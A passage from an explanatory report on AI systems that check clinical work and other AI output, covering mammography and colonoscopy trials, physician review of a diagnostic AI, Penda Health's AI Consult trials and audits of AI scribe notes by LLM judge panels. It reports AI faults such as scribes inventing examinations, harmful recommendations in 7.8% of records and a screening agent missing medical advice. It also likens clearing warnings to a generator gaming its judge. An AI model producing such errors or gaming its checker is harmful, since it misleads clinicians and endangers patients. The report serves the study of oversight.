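Clinicians are justified in relaxing somewhat after a pass, because passed drafts contain fewer errors. In the example, a pass lowers the chance of an error from 5% to 1.7% with the first generator, but only from 1% to 0.7% with the stronger one. A physician who read half as carefully after every pass would be relaxing too much with the stronger generator.

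### Where AI help improved decisions

Large trials of AI in screening have had better results than these small experiments. In Sweden, the MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported reading of their mammograms or to the standard reading by two radiologists. According to Sánchez's review, AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%.

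MASAI also measured how many cancers came to light between screening rounds, a number that would have been higher if false reassurance had led readers to miss many cancers. There were 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with standard reading, which met the trial's criterion for non-inferiority. Sensitivity was higher with AI, at 80.5% compared with 73.8%, and specificity was the same. AI could still have led readers to miss some cancers they would otherwise have found, but any such losses were smaller than the gains.

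Colonoscopy trials support the same conclusion. In one trial of 685 patients, software that marked possible growths on the live video raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, from 40.4% to 54.8%. In a second trial, of 1,058 patients, the share rose from 20.3% to 29.1%.

An eye-tracking study described by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025) found that AI improved radiologists' accuracy and helped them spend more of their attention on suspicious areas. This is compatible with Taib and colleagues' results. If AI draws attention to the places it marks, readers should do better when the marks are right and worse when a cancer lies elsewhere. AI errors made up nearly half of Taib and colleagues' test, far more than would occur in a screening programme.

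The trials tested systems that were good at the task, so they don't show that a weak checker would be safe. The form of the help may also matter. Sánchez suggests that marks on an image work well because a clinician can quickly judge the marked spot, whereas checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. A flag that quotes a patient's kidney result is more like a mark on an image than one that only calls the treatment plan unsafe, which leaves most of the work to the physician.

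### When the clinician is the weaker checker

With GPT-4, it was already doubtful that physicians were a strong final check on written diagnostic cases, though many proposals treat them as one. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to work through such cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. The researchers suggest that physicians mostly failed to benefit from the model because some prompted it badly or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but they didn't test these explanations.

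Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested physicians directly as checkers. Their system, g-AMIE, is built on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and works in four stages:

1. It interviews the patient by text and gives no personal medical advice.
2. It writes a clinical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient.
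3. A physician reads the full conversation, edits the note and the draft message as needed, and either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.
4. In the study, other physicians rated the work before and after the edits.

Patient actors acted out 60 scenarios with g-AMIE, with early-career physicians, and with a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The 20 reviewing physicians had a median of 12 years' experience and did not know who or what had conducted each interview.

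| Author of the draft | Correct diagnosis listed first | Review improved diagnostic quality |
|---|---|---|
| g-AMIE | 81.7% | 6.7% of scenarios |
| Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | 63.3% | 16.7% |
| Early-career physicians | 53.3% | 20.0% |

The better the first draft, the less often review improved it. Edits to g-AMIE's drafts improved diagnostic quality in 4 scenarios and reduced it in 13. An AI checker reviewing a strong generator's output faces the same problem, because it has few errors to find and many correct answers it could make worse.

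Automation bias is an unlikely explanation because the reviewers didn't know which drafts came from an AI, although greater length may have revealed some of them. The reviewers edited freely and said about 40% of the sections needed changes that were probably clinically relevant. Some edits shortened the notes, for example by removing the reasons for a diagnosis. These cuts may have lowered the notes' ratings without making care worse.

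Vedadi and colleagues' study probably underestimates what physicians can do. Its reviewers were new to this way of working, and they saw only a text conversation, so they had no better information than the system they were checking. A physician on a ward can examine the patient, call a relative or remember last week's visit. Better information can make up for less skill, as it did for Ghafouri's smallest judge.

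Review also had value beyond the diagnosis, since physicians sometimes added advice to seek more urgent care or removed invented details, and they took responsibility for the result. Even so, independent raters approved the reviewer's final decision in only half of the g-AMIE scenarios, most often objecting to how the reviewer had edited the note. This approval rate was still higher than for the two human groups.

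A second AI agent within the system screened each message for personal medical advice before the patient saw it, and could rewrite the message up to three times. Raters still found such advice in 10% of the conversations.

For tasks like these, a hospital shouldn't assume that the physician who signs off will catch the errors an AI checker has missed. Systems such as Kiyani and colleagues' learn from the strong check's verdicts, so if that check is a physician who is less accurate than the generator on contested diagnoses, the system will learn its thresholds partly from the physician's mistakes.

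### What might reduce false reassurance

One remedy is to ask clinicians for their own judgement before they see the AI's. Patterson and Kunar cite laboratory studies in which people found more cancers when they read the mammogram before seeing the software's marks than when they saw both together. Telling clinicians to do this may not be enough. The readers in Alberdi and colleagues' study were told to examine the films normally before looking at the software's output, but they still recalled few of the cancers it hadn't marked. A system could require clinicians to record an answer first. Liu and colleagues describe a supervision method for trainees that does this, but the effect of such methods on diagnostic accuracy is still unclear.

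Writing a full note first would also use up the time that an AI scribe saves. A hospital could limit the step to a few dangerous decisions, for example by asking the physician for the intended potassium dose before showing the draft order.

Showing clinicians the reasons for an AI's output has had mixed results. In *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI assisted mammography interpretation*, six radiologists read 200 mammograms. When the AI's result was deliberately misleading, automation bias occurred in 36.1% of readings, but this fell to about 17% when the system highlighted the parts of the image behind its result. However, Liu and colleagues cite evidence that explanations do not reliably reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong advice. Sánchez notes that many explanations are approximations produced after the fact, which may be persuasive even when they don't reflect how the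 system reached its answer.

Evidence a clinician can check should be safer than an explanation that only sounds convincing. For example, a link to the patient's kidney result lets the clinician confirm a flagged problem in seconds. Flags from Fox and colleagues' method for finding omissions can also be checked, because each one names the missing fact.

A pass is harder to support with evidence because there is no single finding to show. The system could list what the checker did and did not check, such as "dose matches protocol; kidney function not checked". This would show the physician what still needs checking and be less misleading than a general "verified" label. But clinicians might not read the list, so it would need testing with them.

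Warnings about a system's limits may help. Patterson and Kunar cite an experiment in which people relied less on detection software after learning that it was more fallible. The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial had received much more instruction than a warning like this, but wrong advice still misled them. A specific warning, such as one that gives the share of missing allergies the checker overlooks, might work better than general teaching about AI.

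Hospitals could also monitor how often clinicians overrule the AI, but Sánchez cautions that the figure is hard to interpret. A rate near zero could mean that clinicians accept everything or that the drafts are good. Having clinicians periodically work without AI would give a clearer comparison and might reveal any loss of skill. At four Polish endoscopy centres, doctors working without AI found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% in the three months after. Other changes over those months could explain the fall. If it reflects lost skill, clinicians who work with a checker for long enough may become worse at catching the errors it misses.

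## Reports from clinics and products in use

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, uses AI Consult, one of the best-studied checkers in daily clinical use. AI Consult checks clinicians' work rather than another model's, so Penda's experience is weak evidence on whether a weaker model can catch a stronger one's mistakes. It is still useful for designing alerts and for judging whether fewer errors make patients healthier.

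Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship, see most of Penda's patients. When an officer finishes a field in the electronic record, such as the diagnosis or the medications, AI Consult sends the record so far to GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick, yellow as a bell that the officer may open, and red as a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge. The officer can still leave the decision unchanged.

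*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, where Penda had randomly given AI Consult to half of its clinicians. Physicians who knew nothing about the tool rated a random sample of the records. In the main study period, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that they made diagnostic errors in about 29% of visits, compared with 35% for clinicians without the tool, and treatment errors in about 49%, compared with 57%. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, and some of its staff co-wrote the paper.

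The study measured the tool together with coaching and feedback, so the checker alone may not explain the results. In the first month, treatment errors were only 4.3% lower with the tool, a difference that could be due to chance. Clinicians who saw the red warnings left nearly as many unresolved as those in the comparison group, for whom the tool ran with its warnings hidden. Penda then made the tool faster, coached clinicians to use it, and showed each one how often they left warnings unresolved compared with their peers. The share of visits with an unresolved red warning fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the warnings, while it stayed at about 40% in the comparison group.

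Korom and colleagues also compared the physicians' ratings with the last colour that the tool gave in each category.

| Final colour | Visits with diagnostic errors | Visits with treatment errors | Visits with errors in tests ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% | 29.4% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% | 32.5% |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% | 30.7% |

Diagnoses and treatment plans rated green were less likely to contain errors, but physicians still found an error in a third of the green-rated treatment plans. For tests, the colour did not predict errors. Some errors were rated green because Penda had deliberately relaxed some thresholds to keep clinicians from ignoring the alerts, not because the model overlooked them. The physicians' ratings were also uncertain. Two physicians rating the same visit had only fair agreement on whether it contained an error (kappa between 0.22 and 0.29).

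### Designing alerts that clinicians use

Penda's first design ran the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change. Penda solved this by running the check after each field, but the answer then had to arrive within seconds. Penda chose GPT-4o partly for its speed and accepted that slower reasoning models might handle difficult cases better. Checks on an AI scribe's notes can usually take longer, so a hospital has less reason to favor a fast model for them.

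The green tick was a late addition. Without it, clinicians kept waiting in case a warning was about to appear. This is a practical reason to show when a check has passed, although the tick could also falsely reassure clinicians, as Patterson and Kunar's experiments with students suggest.

An alert can help without supplying a diagnosis, by prompting an examination that the clinician can do on the spot. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a clinical officer who thought a four-month-old boy had a cold. A yellow alert recommended checking the boy's heart because the heart rate in his record was high. The officer heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

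### Effects on patients

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics worked with or without AI Consult. The trial followed their patients for 14 days. Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but this could be due to chance. The plausible effect ranged from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

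The odds that reviewers considered a diagnosis or treatment plan in the notes appropriate were about 70% higher with the tool. But the trial found no clear change in several specific decisions, such as prescribing antibiotics correctly or diagnosing high blood pressure.

The trial may have been too small to detect a modest benefit, since few treatments failed in either group. Or the tool may have improved the notes more than the care. AI Consult reads only what the clinician types, so a fuller note can turn a red warning green even if the patient gets the same treatment. Penda's coaching in the earlier study rewarded clinicians for clearing red warnings, much as training rewards a generator for output that its judge scores highly. The physicians in that study also rated only the records, so they could not have distinguished better care from better documentation.

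The trial also found that clinicians often didn't fully follow good advice. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice as safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 92% of cases. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% and partly in 57.3%. The panel considered the clinician's response justified in just 28.4%. Because the panel reviewed only red alerts, its review can't measure how many errors the tool missed.

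An earlier version of the tool, which clinicians had to open themselves, gave harmful advice more often than Penda's first audit suggested. In that audit, Penda's quality team reviewed 100 cases and found no unsafe advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026) reports that physicians reviewed 1,469 records from 2024 and found actively harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%). The final notes included 67 of these recommendations. The tool also helped remove all the risk in the clinician's first draft in 118 cases. The gap between zero and 7.8% is very unlikely to be due to chance. The tool may have changed between the two reviews, but the reviewers probably also applied different standards.

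Penda's results also depend on the kinds of mistakes people make. A tired clinician may forget to record a temperature, which a model can easily notice, but a strong generator is less likely to make that kind of mistake.

### One set of notes, many error rates

AI scribes are closer to the pipelines this report covers because a model writes the note. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. The consultations were recorded or scripted, so no real patients were involved. The scribes made the errors themselves, whereas most medical tests use planted errors.

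Claude Opus 5 first searched the notes for possible errors. For each of the 5,898 most important candidates, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then separately tried to show it was not an error, and a third model settled disagreements. The panel confirmed 618 errors, and 31.3% of the notes had at least one. Two scribes recorded physical examinations for telephone consultations. In another case, a clinician said "thumb splint" and immediately corrected it to a wrist brace, but the note recorded the splint as applied.

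Fox and colleagues tested how much the result depended on the judge by changing only the instruction to Claude Opus 5 for 1,295 of the candidates. The strict instruction was to reject a candidate for any defensible reason, and the lenient one was to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before signing.

| Judge and instruction | Candidates confirmed | Notes with a confirmed error |
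|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Full panel, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Changing the instruction mattered far more than changing the model or adding the rest of the panel. A vendor could therefore report that about a quarter of its notes contain errors, or that nearly all of the same notes do, depending on the instruction it used. The instruction also affected comparisons between products. The strict panel confirmed about 4.5 times as large a share of candidates for one scribe as for another. Under the lenient instruction, the largest gap was 1.2-fold, and two products swapped ranks.

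Neither rate is accurate. Two clinicians reviewed separate samples without knowing the panel's verdicts. In those samples, they upheld 32 of the 33 confirmed errors, but they also judged all 13 rejected candidates to be real errors, so the strict panel had evidently been wrong to reject some of them. However, the clinicians accepted 45 of the 46 items overall, so they may have been inclined to agree with whatever they were asked to check.

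The strict panel was most likely to reject suspected errors that required judgement. It confirmed 32.2% of suspected wrong doses and measurements but only 6.1% of suspected omissions. In a sample of 40 rejected omissions, it had rejected ten because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note, where a clinician might not look.

This audit tested real products, but it can't show how a weaker checker performs. The judges were leading models, and the vendors did not disclose which product versions were running, so the capability gap between the scribes and the judges is unknown. The judges checked the notes after the fact, so no clinician saw a flag before signing. The two-stage search cost about $530, or 94 cents a note, which might be acceptable for an audit but expensive for checking every note.

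### When specialists disagree about flags

Human reviewers can cause the same problem. *Auditing what was said* by Misrai, Bruchon and colleagues, which Abou Mrad and colleagues cite, reports an audit of 124 urology consultations. The three urologists disagreed about the AI auditor's flags even though they used the same transcripts and guidelines.

More training for the urologists might not remove all of the disagreement. Abou Mrad and colleagues distinguish questions that have a right answer, such as whether a note kept an instruction to seek emergency care, from questions that may not, such as whether a note is complete enough. Reviewers should settle disagreements about the first kind. For the second, a fair report would show how the checker's verdicts compare with the range of clinicians' views. When a live checker judges questions of the second kind, a threshold that one specialist finds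 useful may give another many unwanted flags.

### Products that check AI answers

Companies now sell checking as a separate service. *MDCalc CrossCover Verifies Clinical Generative AI* (Yesil, 2026) describes a product from MDCalc, a company known for its online medical calculators. CrossCover sits between clinicians and the AI applications they use. It removes identifying details from each question, and its CrossCheck feature compares the AI's answer with established medical evidence.

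MDCalc argues on its blog that language models sound equally confident whether they are right or wrong, and that they can make serious mistakes even when calculating a risk score. It gives the example of a 65-year-old man who hit his head and briefly lost consciousness. A resident reports that the Canadian CT Head Rule is negative and that the man needs no scan. The rule counts an age of 65 or over as high risk, so an ordinary calculator would catch the mistake.

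Yesil makes a good argument for checking, but gives no sensitivity or false-alarm rate for CrossCover and does not name the model that does the checking, if there is one. Comparing an answer with published evidence could catch an invented guideline or a wrong dose limit, but not a danger that depends on a kidney result the clinician never entered.

Scribe vendors publish more figures, but these can be hard to interpret. Fox and colleagues report that one vendor, which claims its notes capture 90.2% of relevant items, counts a missing item as a defect only if the omission is major or critical. Another vendor reported errors in 24.4% of its notes when an automated reviewer checked them and in 6.2% when clinicians checked them without AI help. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite the scribe company Abridge's own account of using AI judges to monitor note quality. Such monitoring may reveal a general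 decline in quality without stopping a particular faulty note.

Fox and colleagues report that NHS England's guidance requires organisations adopting an AI scribe to obtain the supplier's error rate and to keep auditing their own notes. The guidance does not set a standard for counting errors, so a buyer should also ask the supplier which model it used as the judge and for the judge's full instructions.

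The most informative published report on a hospital pipeline would name both the generator and the checker and measure their skill on the same task. Optum's note-writing system comes closest among the examples so far because both its models are named, but its checker was much stronger than its generator.

### What an incident report must record

Incident reports could reveal failures that planned tests miss. Taylor (2026) reports in *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors* that in August 2026 ECRI, a US patient-safety organisation, opened its network to reports of AI-related risks. A description of the harm alone would not show that a checker had let an error through.

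| What to record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| The draft before anyone edited it | Whether the generator made the error |
| Everything the checker received | Whether the checker could have detected the error |
| The checker's verdict, reason and time | Whether it passed the draft, flagged it or failed to run |
| Versions of both models, with the checker's prompt and threshold | Whether investigators can repeat the check |
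| What the clinician saw and did | Whether the clinician overruled a correct flag |
| The correct answer and who decided it | Whether other clinicians would call it an error |

A report that records only the final order and the harm isn't enough to tell what went wrong. Suppose a patient with kidney failure receives 40 mEq of potassium after a checker reviewed the order. If the checker never received the kidney result, the hospital needs to change the checker's input. If it had the result and still passed the order, a better model or prompt might help. If it flagged the order and the physician signed anyway, the problem may lie in the alert.

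Penda's quality team already draws part of this distinction in its safety reviews. For each report involving a clinician with AI Consult, the team asked whether the tool had caused the harm, failed to prevent it, or given a warning that the clinician missed or ignored. Korom and colleagues found no case in which the tool's advice actively caused harm. For reports involving clinicians without the tool, the team used the shadow-mode records to see whether a warning could have helped.

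Incident reports can't supply an error rate because they include only the errors that somebody noticed. If a checker passes a draft, clinicians could even be less likely to report an error in it. A hospital could better isolate the checker's effect by running it on every AI draft, showing its verdicts to a randomly chosen half of clinicians, and keeping it in shadow mode, with verdicts hidden, for the rest. Independent reviewers would then compare the two groups' signed notes and orders. Both groups would need the same training and feedback, since differences in either could also affect the results.
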